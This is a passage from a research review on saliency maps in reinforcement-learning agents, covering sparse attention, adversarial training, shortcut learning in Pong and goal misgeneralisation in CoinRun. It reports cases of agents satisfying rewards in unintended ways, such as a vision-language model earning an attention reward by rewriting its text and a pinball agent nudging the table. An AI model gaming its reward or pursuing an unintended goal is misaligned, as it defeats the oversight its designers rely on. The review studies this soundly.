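| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

The Sparse version played about as well as the standard network or better, but its maps were coarse. The Dense version had crisp maps but scored lower than the standard network in five of the six games. Most of this loss probably comes from sum-pooling rather than the crispness of its maps. Adding sum-pooling to the Sparse version (third column of scores) lowered its scores in every game, to roughly the level of the Dense version everywhere except BeamRider. Sum-pooling discards the positions of objects, which an agent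 needs to put a paddle under a ball.

The effect of forced competition between locations on scores is clearer in another variant, in which Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues made the attention weights sum to 1. The score fell from 5,421 to 3,409 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 2,440 to 1,161 in Seaquest, but changed little in BeamRider and Breakout.

The crisper maps were not consistently better at matching where human players looked, either. One of the paper's measures is the saliency at the points where players looked, in standard deviations above the map's average. In Breakout, the Dense version scored 1.39 and the Sparse version 0.51. In Space Invaders, the Dense version scored −0.23, which is worse than chance, and the Sparse version 1.66.

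### Training on the agent's own salient pixels

SGQN, the method from *Look where you look!*, uses the saliency map during training. At each step, it computes a gradient map of the value estimate $Q(s,a)$ and turns it into a mask $M$ that keeps only the brightest pixels. It then adds a consistency term to the usual loss:

$$L = L_Q + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M, a)\big)^2\Big]$$

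The term is small if the agent's estimate stays the same when everything outside the mask is blacked out. An agent that ignored the screen would also minimize it, and only the ordinary loss $L_Q$ prevents this. SGQN also blends the frame with a random photograph and trains the network to predict the original frame's mask from the blended image. This prediction term rewards features that survive a change of background.

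*Look where you look!* tested each term separately on five simulated control tasks. The unseen scenes replace the background, ground and shadows with video. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training method | Average return in training | Average return in unseen scenes | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (SAC) | 543 | 126 | 23% |
| Consistency term only | 781 | 362 | 46% |
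| Prediction term only | 940 | 375 | 40% |
| Both (SGQN) | 938 | 747 | 80% |

The consistency term alone nearly tripled the return in unseen scenes, although these agents never trained with video backgrounds. Part of that gain came from learning the tasks better, since the training return also rose. Comparing the last two rows avoids this complication, because adding the consistency term to the prediction term left the training return almost unchanged while doubling the return in unseen scenes. This is good evidence that training an agent to rely on its most salient pixels can improve generalisation, even when it doesn't increase training reward.

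It is less clear that concentration itself is responsible. The paper shows sharper maps with the consistency term but compares them only by eye. It also acknowledges that the method depends on reasonably good early maps. If an early map highlights the background, the consistency term trains the agent to rely on the background. The paper further acknowledges that preferring a few important pixels reflects a human idea of how a visual policy should work, and that no theory connects its loss terms to generalisation. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same approach, masking all but the top-ranked pixels of a value gradient to guide what an agent learns before it has a specific task.

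### Hiding everything except objects

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, present OCCAM, a method that changes the agent's input instead of adding a loss term. Software finds the objects in each Atari frame, and OCCAM blacks out everything outside their bounding boxes. Stricter versions fill each box with white, fill it with a colour that marks the object's type, or draw it in a separate image layer for that type. This prevents the agent from relying on the background, but it can still rely on the wrong object.

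In tests of PPO agents on 12 games, with three runs each, the agents often played well even when some masks hid features that look essential. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents that could not see the maze scored 5,880 with object masks and 7,188 with separate layers, compared with 3,174 for agents that saw the ordinary screen. The game has only a few mazes, which are the same every time, so an agent can learn where the walls are by playing.

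In River Raid, the masks hid the river. This made little difference in the normal game, where agents with object masks scored 7,939 and ordinary agents scored 7,849. But it made the agents much less robust when Blüml and colleagues changed the river's course. Those with object masks then scored 2,904, while ordinary agents scored 6,689.

The masks helped with other changes to the games. OCCAM agents coped well when objects changed colour. In a version of Pong where the opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the agent, agents with object masks won by 20 points. Ordinary agents, which tend to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, lost by 4.4. But agents that received no image, only a list of object positions and other properties, lost by the maximum of 21. Their input was the most compact, so the number of features alone cannot explain the masks' benefit. Blüml and colleagues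 suggest that the masks help because convolutional layers favour nearby objects, and the ball bounces directly off the agent's paddle.

### Sparse attention in Dodgeball and Maze

Someone has to decide in advance what OCCAM should hide. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, the agent learns this itself, separately for each frame. The network first divides the screen into patches and describes each with a list of numbers that includes its position. Attention layers then pass information between patches. Each pair of patches in each layer has a random switch that is either open (1) or closed (0):

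$$M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j + \beta)\big)$$

The vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ come from the two patches, $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how many switches are open at the start. With several layers, a patch can affect the action through other patches, so counting open switches is not enough. The method instead counts the open paths from the input to the output, $n_{\text{open}}$, and compares them with the largest possible number, $\mu$:

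$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\alpha - \frac{n_{\text{open}}}{\mu}\right)^2\right]$$

The researcher chooses the target $\alpha$, which was 0.05 in the main experiments. The loss is lowest when the fraction of open paths equals $\alpha$, so it penalises having too few open paths as well as too many.

A network that meets a target of keeping 5% of its paths can still use every patch of the screen. For example, a network with 64 patches, one masked attention layer and a final step that gathers the results has 64 × 64 = 4,096 paths, not counting connections that skip the layer. Five per cent of these is about 205, enough for every patch to keep three. The loss makes the network's internal connections sparse, but its saliency map may or may not become sparse too.

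A mask that works in training can fail on a new level. An ordinary masking network computes its mask from the whole image, so an unfamiliar background can change the mask everywhere. In the first attention layer of the new method, each switch depends only on its two patches, so it behaves the same way on a new level if those patches look the same. Later layers depend on more of the screen, but only through paths that are still open.

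The results support this reasoning. The paper compares agents on ten Procgen games, with ten runs per method. On unseen levels, an ordinary pixel mask raised the average return of an attention network in four games and lowered it in six. The sparse attention mask raised it in all ten, though only slightly in some, such as FruitBot and Leaper.

The paper uses Dodgeball as an example of a game that should benefit from sparsity and Maze as an example of one that should not. The last column is again calculated from the other two.

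| Game and network | Return on the 200 training levels | Return on unseen levels | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball, convolutional | 6.90 | 2.19 | 32% |
| Dodgeball, attention | 5.33 | 3.85 | 72% |
| Dodgeball, sparse attention | 13.24 | 10.95 | 83% |
| Maze, convolutional | 9.26 | 4.69 | 51% |
| Maze, attention | 5.78 | 4.88 | 84% |
| Maze, sparse attention | 9.77 | 5.41 | 55% |

In Dodgeball, sparsity nearly tripled the attention network's return on unseen levels. It also multiplied the return on training levels by 2.5, so most of the improvement came from learning the game better, and only a small part from a narrower gap between training and unseen levels. In Maze, sparsity raised the return on training levels a lot but added only 0.53 on unseen levels, so the gap between the two grew from 0.90 to 4.36. The higher training returns suggest that sparsity also makes attention networks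 easier to train, although the paper presents its method mainly as a way to generalise better.

People who treat a concentrated saliency map as a good sign usually assume that the task needs only a few features. The paper formalizes this assumption by saying that a task has a "sparse-dependent policy" if, in most states, a small subset of the state's variables is enough to choose the next action. The subset may change from one state to the next. Dodgeball comes close to meeting this condition but Maze does not, and the results on unseen levels fit this difference. The assumption is therefore reasonable for some games and wrong for others.

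On Maze's training levels, the sparse network earned a nearly perfect reward of 9.77 with a target of only 5% of its paths. Those paths may have carried enough information to read the whole maze, or the network may have learned to recognise each of the 200 mazes from a few details and recall the route. If it memorised the mazes, a few features would be enough for high reward in training but far too few for success on unseen levels. The convolutional network has a similar gap between training and unseen levels, so memorisation does not require sparsity. Training on many more mazes would help to separate the two explanations, because individual mazes would be harder to recognise.

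The paper also varied $\alpha$, which controls sparsity, and a wide range of values worked about equally well in Maze. Performance must fall as $\alpha$ approaches zero, because at $\alpha = 0$ the agent receives no information from the screen, and just above zero it would have only a few details to act on. The best value presumably depends on the game, and the paper offers no way to find it except by trying several.

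### Why adversarial training makes gradient maps sparse

Adversarial training narrows gradient maps as a side effect. At each step, an attacker slightly changes the input to cause the largest possible error, and the network trains on the altered input. Usually, the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$.

For a linear output $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the worst attack moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction does harm. The output then moves by

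$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Adversarial training therefore has the same effect as a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which favours weights of exactly zero. Suppose a network has to produce an output of 1 from two pixels, and the first carries twice as strong a signal as the second, so that $w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 = 1$. Weights of 1 and 0 have an absolute sum of 1, while weights of 0.8 and 0.4 have a sum of 1.2, so the penalty drives the second weight to zero. If the attacker is instead limited by the root of the summed squares of its changes to the pixels, the penalty is $\epsilon\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$. The best weights are then 0.8 and 0.4, whose root of summed squares is 0.89 compared with 1 for the first pixel alone, so the network keeps using both pixels.

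Chalasani and colleagues proved that, in one-layer networks, adversarial training on average shrinks the weights of features whose association with the correct label is weaker than $\epsilon$. They then compared adversarial training with an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights, using integrated gradients to compute the saliency maps.

| Data | Network | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, weight penalty | Accuracy lost |
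|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | deep | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | deep | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | deep | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushrooms | one layer | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spam e-mail | one layer | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

The two methods are almost equivalent for networks with one layer, where sparse weights directly produce sparse maps. In deep networks, a weight penalty has little effect on the map, because a pixel's influence depends on many layers together. Adversarial training works there because it acts on the sensitivity to the input itself. For small $\epsilon$, the same reasoning applies to any smooth output:

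$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} f(x + \delta) - f(x) \approx \epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

The right-hand side is $\epsilon$ times the total brightness of the gradient map.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turned this approximation into a theorem about networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. They let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow while $\epsilon$ and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) shrink at matching rates. Many classifiers may be equally accurate in this limit. They proved that training selects one that minimises

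$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1 \, d\mu(x) + c\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The first term is the sum of absolute gradients, averaged over the data. The second measures the network's complexity, and $c$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to $\epsilon$. The selected classifier should have zero gradient for many inputs and a sparse gradient for the rest, which lie close to the boundary between the classes.

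Experiments on much larger networks were consistent with the theorem. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarial training lowered the sum of absolute gradients and raised both thresholded sparsity and the Hoyer measure. Even a small $\epsilon$, which barely affected accuracy, made the maps sparser. Neither weight decay nor attacks with a total budget raised the Hoyer measure, as the two-pixel example would suggest. However, the theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard method only for certain losses, and Lunk and colleagues did not study integrated gradients or SmoothGrad.

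The approximation for small $\epsilon$ holds for value functions and log-probabilities as well as for classifiers, so training an agent against attacks on individual pixels should also push it towards sparse gradient maps. The theorem doesn't apply to agents, because it assumes a fixed dataset with correct labels. An agent's data change as it learns, and several actions may be equally good in the same frame.

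The penalty applies equally to every pixel, so it removes pixels that contribute little to the output and keeps those that contribute a lot. It would therefore keep a shortcut that strongly predicts reward in training, which is a reason to interpret sparse maps cautiously.

### Gradient penalties and robustness in policies

Some direct evidence on policies comes from the group that developed LUSR. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, wanted gradient maps as clean as those of the blur method, which took almost a second per frame in their driving simulator, compared with two thousandths of a second for a gradient. Their method, DIGR, trains a new agent (the student) to copy a finished one (the teacher), using the loss

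$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,B_i \le 0.1} G_i\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{student}})\big]$$

$B$ is the teacher's blur map and $G$ is the student's gradient map, both scaled so that the brightest pixel is 1. The first term penalises the student's gradient wherever the teacher's blur map is nearly dark. The second term keeps the student's action probabilities close to the teacher's.

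One experiment used a small grid world where a red agent has to fetch a green object. In the teacher's gradient maps, the agent and the green object had a total saliency of 56, and the empty tiles had 278. In the student's maps, the totals were 73 and 0. The student performed about as well as its teacher in this task, in Breakout and in the driving simulator.

The teacher and student choose almost the same actions, but their gradient maps differ greatly. How concentrated an agent's gradient map is therefore need not reflect how well it plays. Comparing these two agents is a stronger test than comparing agents that differ in skill, because DIGR changes the map while deliberately keeping the behaviour the same.

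In the grid world and the driving simulator, the student withstood four kinds of adversarial attack much better than the teacher. A student that only copied the teacher, without the gradient penalty, was only slightly more robust than the teacher. The approximation above explains much of this. Across the agent, the green object and the empty tiles, total saliency was 334 times that of the brightest pixel for the teacher and 73 times for the student. If the brightest pixel was equally sensitive in both networks, a small attack on all these pixels could move the teacher's output about 4.6 times as far as the student's. The smaller sum of gradients is enough to make the student more robust, whether or not it relies on the right objects.

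Robustness to small attacks does not guarantee robustness to other disturbances. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) found that adversarial training makes agents less sensitive to some fragile features but makes them sensitive to new ones. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) tested changes that do not depend on any particular agent's weaknesses and found that adversarially trained agents were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several of them.

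*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) maps where such weaknesses lie. For each frame of an Atari game, the method finds the direction in which a tiny change to the pixels most quickly shifts the policy away from its preferred action, then combines these directions over ten episodes into a single map. Adversarially trained agents had spikier maps than ordinary agents, and this concentrated sensitivity was a sign of a few sharp weak points. Their vulnerable pixels were also in different places, and their weaknesses varied much more over time.

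### When concentration is part of the training objective

A concentrated map is weaker evidence that an agent is good if training rewarded concentration, because almost every agent may then have one, whatever it has learned. In the earlier example, 80% of good agents and 60% of bad ones had concentrated maps, so seeing one raised the probability that an agent is good from 50% to 57%. If a penalty raises those shares to 98% and 95%, a concentrated map raises the probability from 50% to only 51%.

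A network can also satisfy a reward for its saliency map in unintended ways. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) studied this in a model that writes out its reasoning when answering questions about images. They rewarded the model when its attention fell on the image regions that its reasoning mentioned. To calculate the reward, they measured attention in two of the model's attention heads, units that each compute a separate set of attention weights.

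After training, the model's reasoning was about a third shorter and referred to larger regions, which attention is more likely to fall on. To separate changes in attention from changes in the text, Berger and colleagues ran the old and new models on the same 200 pieces of reasoning. In the two rewarded heads, the share of attention on the mentioned regions was 0.462 both before and after training. Across all the heads in that layer, it rose slightly, from 0.612 to 0.621. The extra reward therefore came mainly from changes in what the model wrote. The attention reward was still useful, since the model averaged 64.3 across 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for a model trained without it.

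An agent that plays games cannot rewrite its task in this way, but it can lower the penalty in other ways. Under an entropy penalty, its convolutional layers can move information to the attended locations. DIGR scales each map by its brightest pixel, so a network can lower the penalty by becoming more sensitive to that pixel without becoming less sensitive to the others.

Sparsifying the map after training is even worse, because it doesn't change the network. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) found in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* that sparsifying the gradient maps of image classifiers this way reduced their agreement with the original maps by more than 82%. Their method instead makes the network's gradients sparser during training, so the map doesn't need to be sparsified afterward.

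Measures that were not part of the training objective are more informative. For an agent trained with an entropy penalty, a blur map would show whether it also relies on a smaller part of the screen. For SGQN and sparse attention, the best evidence of improvement is the return in unseen scenes and levels, which can be measured without a saliency map.

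## Agents that concentrate on the wrong feature

The case for concentrated maps depends on the assumption that an agent that uses few features uses the ones the task needs. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. An agent that scores well by relying on a single shortcut may also have a very concentrated map.

### Why training can favour a shortcut

A small example with invented numbers shows how an easy feature can crowd out the one that matters. Suppose a network has to choose between two actions, coded as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and two features both predict the right choice perfectly. The task feature has the value $y$, and the shortcut has the value $3y$ because its signal is stronger. The network multiplies them by weights $w_t$ and $w_s$, which start at zero, and adds the results. Its probability of choosing correctly is $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. One step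 of training on the usual classification loss then gives

$$m = 3w_s + w_t, \qquad \Delta w_s \propto 3\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \Delta w_t \propto \sigma(-m)$$

The shortcut's weight grows three times as fast as the task feature's and multiplies a signal three times as strong, so the shortcut supplies nine-tenths of the margin. Both weights almost stop growing once the network is nearly always right, because $\sigma(-m)$ is then close to zero. At a margin of 5, the network chooses correctly 99.3% of the time, but only 0.5 of that margin comes from the task feature. Removing the shortcut would reduce accuracy to 62%, and reversing it would reduce accuracy to 2%. Trained without the shortcut, the network could have reached the same margin from the task feature alone.

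Gradient starvation occurs when a model learns little about one feature because it can already succeed using another. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a pattern consistent with this in agents that learned to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Of the 108 agents, 96 trained on one goal object and then on another. When the two objects shared a feature, such as the colour of a red cross and a red ring, the agents valued the second object's new feature much less than when the objects had nothing in common. In this example, the agents could already find the ring by its colour, so they had little reason to learn its shape.

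An agent can also ignore a feature because the reward hardly depends on it. The Ms. Pac-Man agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied did not track the ghosts. Several partly trained agents appeared to track their own position by the corridors they had emptied. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that an agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it. A person knows at once that ghosts are dangerous, but the agent had to infer this from lost future points.

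### A hint planted in the frame

Greydanus and colleagues also built a shortcut on purpose to test whether saliency maps would reveal it. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. These pixels encoded the most probable action under an expert agent's policy. New agents then learned to predict the expert's policy from these frames by supervised learning instead of trial and error. Control agents trained in the same way, but their hint pixels had random values, so they had to rely on the game itself.

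After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level on average. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the agents with useful hints from the control agents by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. The agents with useful hints had most of their saliency on the hint pixels, although the maps also highlighted the ball in some Breakout frames. The control agents' saliency was on parts of the game such as the ball, the paddle and the bricks. Both groups saw hint pixels, so the pixels' brightness or sharp edges alone cannot explain the difference.

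This is good evidence that the blur method can find a shortcut, and that an agent that has learned little about the game can have a narrow map. But the evidence that these agents behave badly is indirect, because Greydanus and colleagues do not report what happened when the hints disappeared or became random. An agent that relied only on the hints would then play almost at random, while one that had also learned to follow the ball might still play fairly well. Testing the trained agents with random hints for a few episodes would have distinguished these cases.

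The hint was also unusually easy to spot because it had its own pixels, away from the action, and no legitimate role in the game. Most of the students Greydanus and colleagues surveyed could tell that something was wrong when they saw a bright row of dots above a Breakout wall. Shortcuts that arise by accident are often harder to spot because they are part of the game.

### The opponent in Pong

In the Atari version of Pong, the computer-controlled opponent keeps moving its paddle towards the height of the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) measured the correlation between the heights of the paddle and the ball, recording both every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames. The Pearson correlation was 99.6%, and two rank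 correlations were 99.5% (Spearman) and 96.4% (Kendall).

If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in the 156-pixel vertical range of play, a correlation of 99.6% means that the opponent's vertical position predicts the ball's with a typical error of about 4 pixels, a quarter of the height of the agent's 16-pixel paddle. The opponent may even be easier to track than the ball, because the game draws the ball with a flicker.

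Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut using agents that are easier to inspect than ordinary networks. Their SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents) first list the objects on the screen, then compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and finally choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

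Delfosse and colleagues then tested ordinary PPO agents, which see only pixels. In the normal game, these agents won by an average of 16.4 points. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agents did about as badly as random play, which loses by 20.7 points. DQN agents had similar losses. Yet the saliency maps of both kinds of agent had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles.

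Those highlights don't reveal the fault because a good player would also use all three objects. The ball's position determines where the paddle has to be, and the opponent's position helps a player decide where to aim. A map can show that the opponent matters to the agent, but not whether the agent uses it to choose a shot or to guess the height of the ball.

Even a perfectly faithful map could look reassuring. Suppose, as a simple model, that an agent moves its paddle to the height

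$$y = w\,y_{\text{ball}} + (1-w)\,y_{\text{opponent}}$$

In training the two heights are almost equal, so every value of $w$ between 0 and 1 earns about the same reward. The gradients with respect to the ball's height and the opponent's height are $w$ and $1-w$. At $w = 0.5$, a map would give the ball and the opponent equal importance, which few people would find suspicious. But if the opponent stops 60 pixels away from the ball's height, the agent's paddle ends up 30 pixels off and misses. To return that shot, the centre of the paddle must be within about 8 pixels of the ball, which requires $w$ to be at least 0.87. An agent can therefore rely heavily on the ball and still miss because it also relies moderately on the opponent.

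Delfosse and colleagues stopped SCoBots from relying on the opponent by removing it from the list of objects and retraining the agents. The new agents won by 17.5 points in the normal game, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots with access to every object, and they could also play against an invisible opponent. Agents that received an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball did not rely on the opponent either. The shortcut was therefore only one of several solutions that scored equally well in training.

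### Simplified games

Hiding the opponent makes the screen unfamiliar, and an agent might fail just because of that. A fairer test keeps every object visible and breaks only the correlation between the opponent's movement and the ball's. The OCCAM study does this with a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the agent. This change should also make the game easier.

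Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test and many like it. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs, so it can recolour, move, freeze or remove individual objects. To check that the changes did not make the games harder, the team had about 130 people play one game each, first in its original form and then with one change. People improved in 13 of the 15 games, did slightly worse in Bank Heist, and did clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. They always played the changed version last, so practice probably explains some of the improvement.

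The table gives the scores before and after each change for three kinds of agent that see only pixels. All three trained only on the original games.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still at times | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
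| Space Invaders, shields moved by 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |

The Pong results support Delfosse and colleagues' explanation, because DQN and PPO went from winning easily to losing badly even though nothing was missing from the screen. IMPALA's score hardly fell. Its weaker initial play does not explain this stability, since C51, another weak agent, fell from 5 to −13.

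Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. *JAXtari* (2026), a project that rebuilds Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly, likewise attributes many high scores to shortcut learning. In Pong the evidence is strong, because the decision tree, the correlation and the repair all point to the same feature. For most of the other games, the only evidence is a drop in score. A drop proves that the policy depends on something that changed, but it does not identify the feature. In Freeway, for example, an agent that has learned to time its crossing between moving cars may have no useful response to a stationary one because, unlike people, it has never seen a parked car.

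Two of the results also show that a drop in score can be hard to interpret. Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo lowers the available score, because the player earns points by punching them. A score of zero still indicates a serious failure, since the agent could have safely collected fruit or climbed to its joey. In Breakout, DQN kept its score when all the bricks turned red, whereas the DQN agents of Beylier and colleagues lost nearly all of their score when their bricks changed colour. The choice of colour may explain the difference, because Atari agents often receive grey images in which some colours look alike, or the agents may have been trained differently. A single recolouring is therefore not enough to show that an algorithm is fragile.

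### What object-based inputs repaired

An agent that receives a list of objects instead of pixels cannot rely on background patterns. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents on the same 15 changes. Colour changes had very little effect, but most changes to how a game works still caused large drops in performance. SCoBots did best, losing less than 30% of it in nine of the 15 games.

Giving the agent a list of objects does not remove the shortcut in Pong, because the opponent is on the list and its height still matches the ball's. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* and call the shortcut undetectable. That is fair for someone who has only the saliency map, but too strong in general, because hiding the opponent reveals the shortcut. Dillies and colleagues argue that agents should learn causal relationships.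 In Pong, whether the agent returns the ball depends on where the ball is, however the opponent moves.

Learning causes from observation is difficult, though. Dillies and colleagues' method, COMET (Causal Object-centric Model Extraction Tool), monitors a game's memory and searches for simple equations that describe how each value changes. In Pong, it correctly found the variables for the ball's speed, but it also set the opponent's vertical speed equal to the ball's. In fact, the opponent moves up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below. The search selected the wrong rule because it is simpler and fits nearly every frame. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed directly and checking whether the opponent's speed still matches it. They did not train any agents on COMET's models, so whether such models would prevent shortcuts remains untested.

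Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the list describes positions. Object-based agents usually receive each object's place on the screen, so they may have to learn the same response again for every place where a situation can occur. Derstroff and colleagues instead give positions and speeds relative to a chosen anchor, which in Atari games is usually the player:

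$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{anchor}}$$

The agents were trained on 13 Atari games and tested on HackAtari changes, which were available for ten of the games. Another test shifted the whole picture without changing the game. The table gives the share of performance that the agents lost.

| Input and network | HackAtari changes | Whole picture shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Screen positions, transformer | 30% | 50% |
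| Relative positions, transformer | 4% | about 1% |
| Screen positions, simple network | 62% | 44% |
| Relative positions, simple network | 7% | 5% |
| Pixels, convolutional network | 7% | 88% |

Using relative positions made object-based agents much more robust. The formula guarantees stability when the picture moves, because a shift changes both positions by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. The gains on the HackAtari changes are more informative because they don't follow from the formula.

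The 7% loss for pixels looks small next to the collapses that Blüml and colleagues found. The two studies used different sets of games, and Derstroff and colleagues summarise their results with an interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters. An agent could fail completely in a quarter of the cases without affecting that average.

Relative positions also cannot remove the shortcut in Pong. With the agent's paddle as the anchor, the input includes the vertical distance to the opponent's paddle, which is the relation that the SCoBots' decision tree relied on. The method removes the dependence on absolute position but keeps every correlation between objects. Someone also has to choose the anchor. In a simple game of tag, agents averaged 22.4 catches per episode when the anchor was the player but only 0.7 when it was an irrelevant moving object.

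### The right object and the wrong goal

An agent may notice every object that matters and avoid every danger, yet pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Brown and Young define goal misgeneralisation as competent behaviour directed at an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training. It differs from an ordinary failure, in which the agent becomes confused or gets stuck.

The best-known example is CoinRun. In the original game, the coin is always at the far right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same reward. When researchers moved the coin to random places, agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. They sometimes picked it up by accident. Agents missed the coin less often when some of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

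A map from the original game could easily mislead here. An earlier analysis of one CoinRun agent, from the same study that edited the agent's network, had found that the coin contributed positively to its value estimate. The researchers who moved the coin tested that agent and found that it, like their own, ignored the coin. In their own agent, the coin generally stopped contributing positively to the value estimate once it was in an unusual place, and the estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the end of the level. The early highlight on the coin may have been accurate, since a coin in the usual place does mean that the end is near, but it did not show that the agent was pursuing the coin.

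The problem is even harder when two possible goals share the same pixels. In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow gem in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so it had learned to look for the colour. A saliency map from training would have highlighted the gem whether the agent had learned its colour or its shape. But Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour for their maze agents. Crosses were the most influential shape and black was the least influential colour. Their agents' choices were also fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often.

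An agent can also learn the wrong goal because the reward encourages it, as in Kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues point out that staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys can earn more points than climbing up to rescue the joey. When they added a reward for moving towards the joey, their SCoBots completed the level every time. In CoinRun the reward was correct, but agents could earn it in the training levels by pursuing a simpler goal than the intended one.

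### Concentration and behaviour in four combinations

Researchers have documented every combination of concentrated or diffuse saliency with good or bad behaviour. Three of the four cells below contain agents from the LUSR driving study, which are easy to compare because they drove in the same game and the researchers used the same blur method. The fourth cell has several candidates, but these exclude the DQN agents of Beylier and colleagues because their object profiles do not measure concentration over the whole frame.

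All the classifications as concentrated or diffuse were made by eye. The cases show that all four combinations can occur, but not how common each one is.

| Saliency | Good behaviour | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | The LUSR driving agent kept 97% of its score in altered scenery (robustness). | The Pong agents of Delfosse and colleagues, with highlights on three small objects, fell to the level of random play when the opponent became invisible (robustness). The pinball agent won by nudging the table and never used the flippers (intended goal). The hint agents of Greydanus and colleagues probably belong here too, but nobody reported a test without the hints. |
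| Diffuse | The CycleGAN driving agent kept 99% of its score in altered scenery (robustness). | The CURL driving agent kept 5% of its score in altered scenery (robustness). |

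## Whether a concentrated map is faithful to the agent

All of these classifications depend on the assumption that a saliency map shows what the agent uses, which measures of concentration don't test. Suppose a saliency method always marks only the top left pixel, regardless of the agent or what is on the screen. On an 80 by 80 frame, its maps have a Gini index of 0.9998, an entropy of 0 and a Hoyer measure of 1, which are the best possible scores. The scores would be the same for an expert agent and for a network with random weights.

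An edge detector reveals almost nothing about an agent, but its output can look like a convincing saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared an image classifier's saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which only marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. In Pong, an edge detector would outline the ball, the paddles and the score display, and many people would accept the result as the map of a competent agent.

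### Randomising the network

If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. The parameter sanity check of Adebayo and colleagues tests this in four steps:

1. Make a saliency map of the trained network for some input.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make a new map for the same input.
3. Randomise the next layer as well, make another map, and continue until the whole network is random.
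4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by the rank correlation of their pixels.

Among methods for image classifiers, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized.

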